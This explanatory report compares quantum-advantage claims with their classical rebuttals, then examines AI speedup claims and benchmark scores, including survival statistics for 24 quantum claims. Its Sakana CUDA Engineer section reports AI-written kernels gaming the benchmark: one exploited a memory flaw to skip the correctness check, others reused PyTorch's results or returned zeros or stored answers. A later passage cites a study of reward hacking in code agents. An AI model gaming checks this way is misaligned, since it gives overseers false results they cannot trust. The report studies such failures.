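They estimated that extending the method to four-qubit correlations on the largest problem would take hundreds of thousands of processor-years. They had also since run the annealer on 3,367 qubits. Tindall and colleagues' paper now includes a 192-qubit diamond lattice and error checks on up to 900 qubits. These additions weaken the objection about size but not the others.

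After *Science* published that paper in 2026, D-Wave (2026) told investors that its result stood. Quantum Computing Report relays the company's finding that belief propagation breaks down on strongly coupled three-dimensional problems and on bicliques. In June, Sels (2026), one of Tindall's co-authors, simulated bicliques with a different method. *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* replaces each qubit with a classical spinning magnet and gives it a random starting direction to imitate quantum uncertainty. A qubit with many neighbours is affected mostly by their average, which is nearly classical, so the approximation improves as the problem grows. The method gave a critical exponent of 5.96, compared with a theoretical value of 6, and requires little enough computation to simulate tens of thousands of qubits.

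So the dense connections that tensor networks can't handle make the problem easy for a much simpler program. However, Sels did not sample from the full distribution and left out a pairing of qubits specific to D-Wave's hardware. Nobody appears to have matched D-Wave's results on the strongly coupled three-dimensional problems at the longest times. The claim is much narrower than it was in 2024, but rivals have not overturned all of it.

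### Quantum Echoes

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of 2025 measures how far a small disturbance spreads. The chip runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. If the disturbance has not reached the measured qubit, the two runs cancel and the reading is exactly 1. The harder version repeats this sequence and produces a single number that another quantum computer could reproduce, unlike the output of random circuit sampling. With 65 qubits, each circuit took 2.1 hours on the chip, compared with an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, about 13,000 times as long.

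Belief propagation had already damaged IBM's and D-Wave's claims, so it was the obvious method to try against Google's. In *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) found in April that it failed on circuits of only 23 qubits. The circuits create so much entanglement that a program can hardly compress the state. The same program worked when the team swapped in gates that entangle weakly, which supports this explanation. However, the team works at Google, and an outside group with a stake in breaking the claim might have tried harder.

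In a 2026 paper on the field, the philosopher of science Amit Hagar questions Google's reason for rejecting a classical shortcut. According to Google's own supplement, the shortcut removes some gates and would take minutes to hours per circuit on Frontier. Google rules it out because nobody can check its error at 65 qubits, but nobody can check the chip's error at that size either. Google compared the chip with exact answers only up to 40 qubits and relied on an error model beyond that. The ratio of 13,000 is also small for this field. Better contraction orders alone cut the estimate for Sycamore by more than that factor within four months, although Google's 2025 baseline already included such improvements.

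### Twenty-four claims

LaRose lists eleven claims, and adding thirteen that he omitted or that came later brings the total to 24. The two he classed as challenged, USTC's 2021 random-circuit experiments, now count as weakly refuted because USTC's own estimates of how long the Frontier supercomputer would take to simulate them have fallen to seconds and minutes. "Partly answered" means that a classical method covers some of the claimed problems. This applies to D-Wave's claim and to a trapped-ion simulation of interacting particles, for which a classical algorithm reproduces only the cases without interactions.

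| Claim | Announced | First serious reply | Time until overturned | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 53 qubits | Oct 2019 | Oct 2019 | 24 months | Refuted (after 56 months) |
| Jiuzhang | Dec 2020 | May 2021 | 30 months | Weakly refuted |
| Zuchongzhi 2.0 | Jun 2021 | Dec 2021 | 42 months | Weakly refuted |
| Jiuzhang 2.0 | Jun 2021 | Aug 2021 | 23 months | Weakly refuted |
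| Zuchongzhi 2.1 | Sep 2021 | Nov 2021 | 39 months | Weakly refuted |
| Borealis | Jun 2022 | Jun 2023 | 12 months | Weakly refuted |
| Sycamore, 67 qubits | Apr 2023 | None | – | Standing |
| Sycamore, 70 qubits | Apr 2023 | None | – | Standing |
| Jiuzhang 3.0 | Apr 2023 | Jun 2023 | 6 weeks | Weakly refuted |
| IBM, Ising model | Jun 2023 | Jun 2023 | 12 days | Refuted |
| D-Wave, spin glasses | Mar 2024 | Mar 2025 | – | Partly answered |
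| Quantinuum H2 | Jun 2024 | None | – | Standing |
| Willow, random circuits | Dec 2024 | None | – | Standing |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | Dec 2024 | None | – | Standing |
| Quantum Echoes | Jun 2025 | None | – | Standing |
| Jiuzhang 4.0 | Aug 2025 | None | – | Standing |
| BlueQubit, peaked circuits | Oct 2025 | Feb 2026 | 4 months | Refuted |
| Trapped-ion particle simulation | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | – | Partly answered |
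| Quantinuum Helios | Nov 2025 | None | – | Standing |
| IBM, line without T gates | Apr 2026 | Nov 2026 | 6 months | Refuted |
| IBM, line with T gates | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 | Under 8 weeks | Weakly refuted |
| IBM, ring | Sep 2026 | Sep 2026 | 8 weeks | Refuted |
| IBM, revised ring | Nov 2026 | None | – | Standing |
| IBM Nighthawk r2 | Late 2026 | None | – | Standing |

Rivals have overturned twelve of the 24 claims, but they have had seven years to attack some and only days to attack one. A fairer count of how many fail within 18 months, for example, would include only claims announced at least 18 months ago. It would leave out all newer claims, even those that have already failed.

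The last column below applies the Kaplan–Meier method to all 24 claims. Medical researchers use this method when some patients joined a trial late. Each time a claim is overturned, the method calculates what share of the claims observed for at least that long survived, then multiplies these shares together.

| Time since announcement | Claims at least that old | Overturned within that time | Estimate from all 24 claims |
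|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 3 (15%) | 23% |
| 12 months | 19 | 3 (16%) | 27% |
| 18 months | 14 | 3 (21%) | 32% |
| 24 months | 12 | 4 (33%) | 38% |
| 36 months | 10 | 6 (60%) | 54% |

These figures are rough. Even if the claims were independent, the 24-month estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 59 per cent. Counting the two partly answered claims as overturned would raise the estimate to 47 per cent. The claims are far from independent, since 18 of the 24 were made with machines built by Google, USTC and IBM, and about seven pieces of classical work account for all twelve failures. Four entries would look different if nobody had thought of exploiting photon loss in 2023.

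Deciding which claims to list also takes judgement. Hagar counts more than 40 announcements of this kind since 2018, many of them presumably too vague for anyone to refute. A claim can also remain unrefuted simply because few people have tried to refute it.

Splitting the claims by task is more informative than the overall rate.

| Task | Claims | Overturned | Partly answered | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
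| Random circuit sampling | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Boson sampling | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Simulating physical systems, including Quantum Echoes | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Structured circuits with checkable output | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The four claims based on structured circuits that failed did so within about six months. Claims based on random circuits took longer to fail, and only the three from before 2022 have failed. The size of the experiment matters as well as the task, because each later random-circuit experiment was much harder to simulate than those three.

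### Hagar's closed loop and Aaronson's reply

Hagar (2026), in *The NISQ Trap*, argues that the failures were bound to happen. NISQ ("noisy intermediate-scale quantum") refers to today's machines without full error correction. By his account, every flagship demonstration on such machines except Quantum Echoes was overturned within eighteen months. Researchers either reproduced each one classically or showed that it relied on structure a classical program can exploit, or a theorem covered it.

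Hagar's explanation is that noise restricts a machine to shallow or strongly structured circuits, which are the ones classical programs compress best. His leading example is the trapped-ion simulation. The particles started in pairs because the hardware could prepare them that way, and the classical algorithm used the pairing to reduce an exponentially long sum to one manageable expression. The algorithm stopped working where interactions between the particles broke up the pairing pattern. Hagar concludes that only error correction can solve this problem.

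In July 2026, Aaronson replied in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that sampling experiments had clearly surpassed existing classical computers about two years earlier, barring a breakthrough in algorithms. Quantinuum's machines are no longer very noisy. He thinks the main weakness of these experiments now is that nobody can check the samples directly. He cited Quantum Echoes and simulations of electrons on a two-dimensional grid as results that can be checked.

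Much of their argument in the comments concerned Google's Willow chip. Hagar concedes that nobody has reproduced its samples, but he counts the claim as closed because of an October 2025 theorem by Lee and colleagues on noisy random circuits. Aaronson objected that the running time in that paper grows exponentially with circuit depth. Hagar answered that a later theorem in the same paper removes the dependence on depth. Aaronson replied that this works only once noise has wiped out nearly all the signal, whereas the experiments still measure a signal. Hagar disputed that reading of the mechanism, but he agreed that the theorem depends on an unproven assumption and concerns growth rates, not particular machines. Given that concession, Willow does not belong on a list of defeated claims.

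The dates don't support Hagar's figure of eighteen months either. Of the 14 claims that are at least that old, rivals overturned only three within eighteen months. The difference comes partly from his broader definition of failure and partly from his dating. In *A Hamiltonian that was solved with a pencil in 1931*, Hagar says the Sycamore claim was overturned after fifteen months, which roughly fits Pan and Zhang's March 2021 calculation. But the strings in that calculation were correlated, and a full run with independent strings came only 24 months after the claim.

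His explanation fits the record better than his deadline does. Nine of the twelve failures support it. Eight involved structured circuits or lossy boson sampling, and the ninth was IBM's Ising experiment, where most of the gates hardly affected the answer. The other three are the early random circuits, which have no such structure. Tensor networks simulated those mostly by doing an exponentially large calculation more efficiently.

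Aaronson is right that none of the recent random-circuit claims has fallen, but their survival so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three early claims also lasted two years and five of the seven still standing are less than three years old. Google's two runs of April 2023 are better evidence. They have stood for 43 months, longer than any claim that failed, and the estimates for them already include the tricks that beat Sycamore. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* adds that the known methods still take exponentially longer on harder circuits and gain from noise only in proportion to the fidelity. A program that overcame either limit at practical sizes would put all seven claims in doubt.

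### Limits that nobody can beat

A few experiments avoid the problem of a moving baseline because mathematicians have proved a limit on classical performance. One uses the magic square game, in which a referee assigns one player a row and the other a column of a three-by-three grid, and each player fills in their three cells with +1s and −1s. The entries in the row must multiply to +1 and those in the column to −1, and both players must enter the same number in the cell where the row and column cross. They can plan beforehand but can't communicate during play.

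No complete grid meets these rules, because the product of all nine cells would have to be +1 when multiplied row by row and −1 when multiplied column by column. The best classical plan therefore fails for at least one of the nine combinations of row and column, so it wins at most 8/9 of the time. *Quantum advantage with noisy shallow circuits in 3D* (2019) notes that players who share entangled qubits can win every time. *Quantum-Classical Separation in Bounded-Resource Tasks Arising from Measurement Contextuality* (2025) describes how Google played the game with four qubits, 100,000 times for each combination. Google beat the classical limit, according to TechSpot's *Google shows its quantum chip can win a logic game*, and *Science* published the result in November 2026.

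No future algorithm can overturn the figure of 8/9, but it applies only to players who can't communicate. A simple classical program that sees both the row and the column can win every round, so the result is evidence about quantum correlations, not computing speed.

Proofs about shallow circuits have a similar restriction. *Comparing two cohomological obstructions for contextuality* (2022) describes how games of this kind become computing problems that a quantum circuit of fixed depth solves perfectly and a classical circuit of fixed depth can't solve reliably. If the classical circuit's gates each take only a few inputs, information can't travel between distant bits, just as the players can't talk. An ordinary computer avoids this limit because it can use more steps.

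In complement sampling, the classical player gets less information than the quantum player. Someone secretly divides all N = 2^n strings of n bits into two equal groups, A and B. The classical player gets one string from A and must return one from B. Of the N − 1 strings it did not receive, N/2 are in B, so a guess succeeds with probability N/(2(N − 1)), which is 2/3 for two bits and 0.5005 for ten. The quantum player receives a superposition of every string in A, turns it into a superposition of the strings in B and measures it, which ideally works every time. Starr (2026) reports in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* that Quantinuum's H2 stayed above the classical limit with up to 55 qubits.

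The two players in this game start from different inputs, and unequal inputs have produced an illusory speedup before. In 2016, two theorists published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known classical one, provided that the data came in a special structure. Two years later, Ewin Tang published a classical algorithm that used the same structure and eliminated the exponential advantage. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) similarly warns that speedups proved for a "black box" that the player may query but not open may not hold in practice, since a real classical program might be able to look inside.

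Complement sampling has a box of this kind. A random half of 2^55 strings has no short description, so a practical experiment must generate its groups from a compact recipe. *Provable and Verifiable Quantum Advantage in Sample Complexity* (Benedetti, Buhrman and Weggemans, 2025) bases the practical version on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

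## AI speedup claims measured against weak rivals

Most AI speedup claims, like most quantum ones, are made without a proof of how fast a rival method could be. Researchers time a new system against an existing method, usually one they chose and set up themselves, and report the ratio. If the existing method is slow or badly set up, the ratio can be large even when the new system is not especially fast.

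### Machine-learning solvers for fluid equations

Some of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from fluid mechanics. Engineers describe moving air and water with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. A standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates approximate values step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers have tried to get answers faster by training neural networks, typically on data from standard solvers.

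In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82, of which 76 reported beating the standard solver.

They call a baseline weak if the comparison breaks either of two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A network is often less accurate than the solver that produced its training data, but that solver would also run much faster on a coarser grid, at lower accuracy. Without this rule, running any solver on a coarser grid would count as a huge speedup. The second rule is to compare with a good method for the particular equation, because the best methods can be orders of magnitude faster than mediocre ones. Google's 2019 estimate followed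 the first rule, since it assumed a simulation as noisy as the chip, but broke the second.

Of the 76 papers, 60 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline, 14 used a fair one and 2 were unclear. Speedups tended to be smaller against fair baselines, with examples such as factors of 2 and 4.1, than against weak ones, where they included factors of 32,253 and a million.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. These are six of them:

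| Problem | Network's speed as published | Network's speed against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions, another paper | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| A pattern carried along by a steady flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
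| Burgers' equation, another paper | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the top row, the original baseline used a grid of 64 by 64 points, while the stronger one used only 7 by 7 cells. The standard solver beat the network in seven of the ten papers. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, so networks might do better on more complicated problems. But the published speedups leave out the time spent generating data and training the network.

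Researchers also rarely publish failures. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on a type of neural network that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of them mentioned relative speed in the abstract, while 61 of the 76 papers that reported a win did. An average of published speedups therefore includes mostly wins.

The machine-learning papers faced much less opposition than Google's quantum claim, which IBM answered before Google had officially made it. According to McGreivy and Hakim, machine-learning researchers often lack the expertise to pick the strongest solver for comparison, and the numerical analysts who have it tend to study the theory of their methods and publish too few benchmarks.

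### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA, an extension of C and C++. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, comes with ready-made kernels for common operations. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's.

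*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models translated PyTorch code into a kernel and then rewrote it repeatedly, learning from the fastest versions that passed a correctness test. The paper's overall results were far below the advertised range. On the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark, the median speedup over PyTorch was 1.34. The abstract gave 1.52, which covers only the 186 tasks where the new kernel at least matched PyTorch. On complete neural networks, the AI's kernels were typically slower than code optimized automatically by PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, with a median speedup of 0.92.

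*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports a speedup of about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, one of the biggest gains. Such a matrix has zeros everywhere except on its main diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix. For n × n matrices, that takes n² multiplications, while a program that treats the zeros like any other numbers does n³. A large speedup over such a program can therefore be real but not much of an achievement.

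Other speedups were not real. Outsiders tested the kernels within days, and Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one tester measured a threefold slowdown. Import AI (2025) describes how another user traced some of the results to a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana's system had spoofed the benchmark, in the sense used for the XEB score. By 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had confirmed the exploit and apologised. Its team had already caught the system reusing PyTorch's results and discarded those kernels, so it knew to look for cheating but still missed this exploit.

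In September, the company published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A new version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but this fell to 1.49 times when the researchers left out flawed tasks. Kernels that exploited the flaws had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

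Some of the flawed tasks had correct outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could dominate them, so a kernel that returned only zeros might pass. Others gave nearly the same output for every random input, so a kernel could return a stored answer instead of computing one. In others, the PyTorch version was needlessly slow. The team built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs, and the best speedups on it were about 2.5x. The abstract on Sakana AI's web page for the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, gives no speedup figure.

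### AI-written kernels in 2026

AI systems now write kernels that often run faster than those from standard compilers and, on five contest tasks, faster than those in a specialist library. The size of the reported speedup depends heavily on which rival kernels they are compared with.

*CUDA Agent* (2026) and PyTorch's *KernelAgent* measure their kernels against torch.compile. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) uses as its baseline the compiler for Triton, a language that lets programmers write kernels without managing every detail of the chip. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes contest entries measured against FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels for running language models.

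| Source | Tasks | Rival | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CUDA Agent* | KernelBench, short sequences of operations | torch.compile | 2.80 |
| PyTorch | KernelBench, single operations | torch.compile | 1.56 on average |
| *AI as a Compiler* | Ten kernels from machine-learning papers | Triton compiler | 0.97 to 3.34 |
| *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* | Five contest tasks | FlashInfer | 1.12 to 29.68 |

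The tasks differ from row to row, so the table can't show how much of each gain comes from a weak rival. The original Sakana paper allows a cleaner comparison because its team timed the same kernels against two rivals. On complete neural networks, the median speedup was 1.29x over plain PyTorch but 0.92x over the compiler, which is a slowdown. The wide range in the contest probably means FlashInfer's kernels were well tuned for some tasks and poorly tuned for others.

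The gain also depends on how much room the task leaves for improvement. In *AI as a Compiler*, the largest gains came where the AI could reorganise the calculation and the movement of data. Where memory speed was the main limit, the AI's kernels ran about as fast as the compiler's.

People still contribute to some of these results. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, kernels from fully autonomous agents were slower than those that agents wrote with human help. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that produce kernels without any hand-written CUDA, but people step in at chosen points. Those agents can edit only the kernel, so they can't cheat by changing the test code.

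Kernel writers also have a useful lower limit on running time, which Google lacked in 2019. If an operation has to read 8 gigabytes and the chip can read 8 terabytes per second, no kernel can finish in less than a millisecond. The benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measures kernels against hardware limits of this kind. A better rival can't change these limits, although a new chip can. Cheating is still a problem. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts by three leading models to improve kernels and algorithms. It keeps some tasks hidden from the agent to check whether gains on the visible tests carry over.

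### Matrix multiplication records

In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found ways to multiply small matrices using fewer multiplications than any known method. The standard method uses 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes only 7 multiplications instead of 8. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in 7 × 7 = 49.

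AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only in characteristic 2, a form of arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, so the method gives wrong answers for ordinary numbers. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved its record for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 96 multiplications to 95.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models write and improve programs, followed in May 2025. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes, and improved the best known result for 14 and matched it for 38.

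The 48-multiplication method needed complex numbers even for matrices of real numbers. A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed that requirement in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the fact that inserting a matrix V and its inverse between A and B leaves the product unchanged, since (AV)(V⁻¹B) = AB. A and B can also be multiplied by extra matrices on their outer sides, as long as this is undone at the end. Each choice of extra matrices turns one method into another with the same number of multiplications, and they found a choice that made every coefficient in AlphaEvolve's method a fraction. The same technique worked on another of AlphaEvolve's records, which multiplies a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix in 63 multiplications, down from the previous best of 66.

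Dumas and colleagues also note in a footnote that someone had announced a similar 48-multiplication result before AlphaEvolve. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* nevertheless credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-multiplication method, for both real and complex numbers.

Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, because the method may need more additions. Besides its 48 multiplications, Dumas and colleagues' version takes 315 additions and scalings. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) takes 284, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) takes 204. If a method with a additions and scalings treats a larger matrix as nested 4×4 blocks, the total number of operations for n rows and columns is

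(1 + a/32) × n^2.792 − (a/32) × n²

For 64×64 matrices and a = 204, this gives 789,504 operations, about 1 per cent fewer than the 798,967 needed by Strassen's original method, which uses 18 additions per step. But decades ago Shmuel Winograd reduced those 18 additions to 15, and his version needs only 685,414 operations. The new method needs fewer operations than Winograd's only for matrices with more than a million rows.

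Theorists separately track the best known upper bound on how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows as the matrices get very large, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an improvement to that bound.

The footnote raised doubt about whether AlphaEvolve's method was the first, and later versions are more useful, but the method is still correct. Anyone can expand its 48 products and confirm that they combine into the correct 16 entries of the answer.

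### Results that no rival can overtake

A speedup compares two methods, so somebody can shrink it by improving the slower one. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that funders give machine-learning researchers problems whose answers people can check but that standard methods can't solve, or can solve only with extreme effort. A solution to such a problem may need no baseline, just as a proof or a counterexample needs none.

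The Jacobian conjecture was a problem of this kind. It concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length, with each new number calculated by a polynomial. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never flattens a region, so points close together always end up in different places. According to the conjecture, points far apart must then end up in different places too, which would make the map reversible.

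On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found using the company's Claude Fable 5 model, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this quickly by hand, which isn't possible for random circuit sampling. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

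Finding the map was much harder. A formula in the mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) implies that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero. A general map of the same degree consists of three polynomials with only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

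*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, and no later work by mathematicians or AI systems will change that. The two-dimensional case remains open.

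A long proof is harder to check than three polynomials. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Those three manuscripts were wrong when OpenAI posted them, and showing this did not require a better competing method, whereas Google's estimate of 10,000 years was overturned by a faster method.

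About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, explains how to read such code. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person must still confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. The post's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation of the theorem is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

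For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem.

A correct proof also doesn't show how often the system succeeds. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9 per cent of them. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Correctness doesn't settle whether the company followed academic norms, either. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research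 misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints about earlier papers, and OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for their correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

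## What AI benchmark scores have and have not predicted

Google's estimate of 10,000 years fell because other people found faster programs. An AI model's benchmark score usually doesn't depend on competing methods in this way. If a model solves a quarter of a set of mathematics problems, later work by competitors can't lower that score.

The score can still stop meaning what readers took it to mean. The test questions may have been in the model's training data (contamination). The developer may have run many tests and published only the best result, or the grading may be wrong. Eventually the leading models may all score so high that the test no longer separates them (saturation). Discrediting an AI score for any of these reasons removes a measurement but doesn't make the model weaker, and by then the developer has often trained a better one.

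### FrontierMath: 25 per cent, 10 per cent, 97.6 per cent

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. When o3 came out in April 2025, Epoch tested the public version and got about 10 per cent. Dataconomy (2025) reports that two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini-high and o4-mini, did better than o3.

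The two figures came from different tests. OpenAI let a pre-release model use a lot of computation on each problem, while Epoch tested the model that customers could use. OpenAI's chart showed a darker bar of about 7 per cent inside the 25 per cent bar, presumably for a single attempt, but OpenAI did not explain the difference. Extra attempts can greatly change a score. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 93 per cent chance of solving it at least once in twelve tries.

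OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath and owned its content (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and many contributors did not know that an AI company was paying for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that Epoch should have been more open with them. The arrangement created an obvious risk of contamination, though nobody seems to have shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

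An employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity in the post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, was "really freaked out" by o3's score of 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, the employee concluded that both had overreacted, noting that o3-mini, which the public could already try, scored 20 per cent.

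That was a fair judgement of o3 but would have been a very poor forecast. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in July 2025, seven months after the o3 announcement. The same month, Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, and the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, a figure Latent Space reported the day the model launched.

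Converting the scores to odds allows a rough comparison between the o3 correction and the later rise. The correction from 25 to 10 per cent cut the odds of a right answer from 1:3 to 1:9, a factor of three. The later rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent increased the odds from 1:19 to about 41:1, a factor of roughly 770 in 14 months. At a steady pace, the odds would have tripled every 2.3 months. By this measure, the result OpenAI announced was only a couple of months ahead of the model it eventually sold.

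The comparison is rough because o3's score came from easier problems and Epoch revised Tier 4 in the meantime. But even if the true figure were six months, anyone who judged AI's mathematical ability by the correction would have been badly wrong.

The improvement also showed up outside the benchmark. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. An Anthropic model had produced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture two months earlier, and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts followed a month later. Contamination can't explain a solution to a problem that nobody had solved before. Epoch AI applies this principle in its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of questions that mathematicians have not solved. Its article *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses the benchmark and also argues that saturation is less alarming than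 it looks.

A test that models have saturated seems to have measured their progress properly until they reached the top, but it can't measure any further progress. A successor to Astra could gain at most 2.4 points on Tier 4, however much better it was. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests exploring and solving unfamiliar environments. According to the foundation behind that test, Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

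Models can also improve in ways that a benchmark score doesn't measure, such as speed. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for Astra and 65.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol took about 75.

### Publishing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, probably the most closely watched AI leaderboard in 2025, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns millions of these votes into a rating for each model, much like a chess rating.

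*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The top rankings also changed suspiciously fast. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model took it on 20 November, and a different Google model took it the next day.

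To see how much this practice could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. A 17-point gap means the higher-rated model should win only about 52 per cent of votes, but the scores were so close together that chance alone could move a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

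The margin of error on each score was about plus or minus 20 points. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good, the best score would have been roughly 20 points too high on average with margins like these. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result in the same way that printing only the most likely of many candidate strings raises an XEB score. Further votes after release would gradually lower a score that was high by luck, but they would not remove the advantage of a version that suited the Arena's voters unusually well. The Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers got.

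Companies could also train on the Arena's questions. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 per cent lifted its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The added data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Such training makes the score less informative in much the same way as strict contamination, although the model need not have seen the exact questions.

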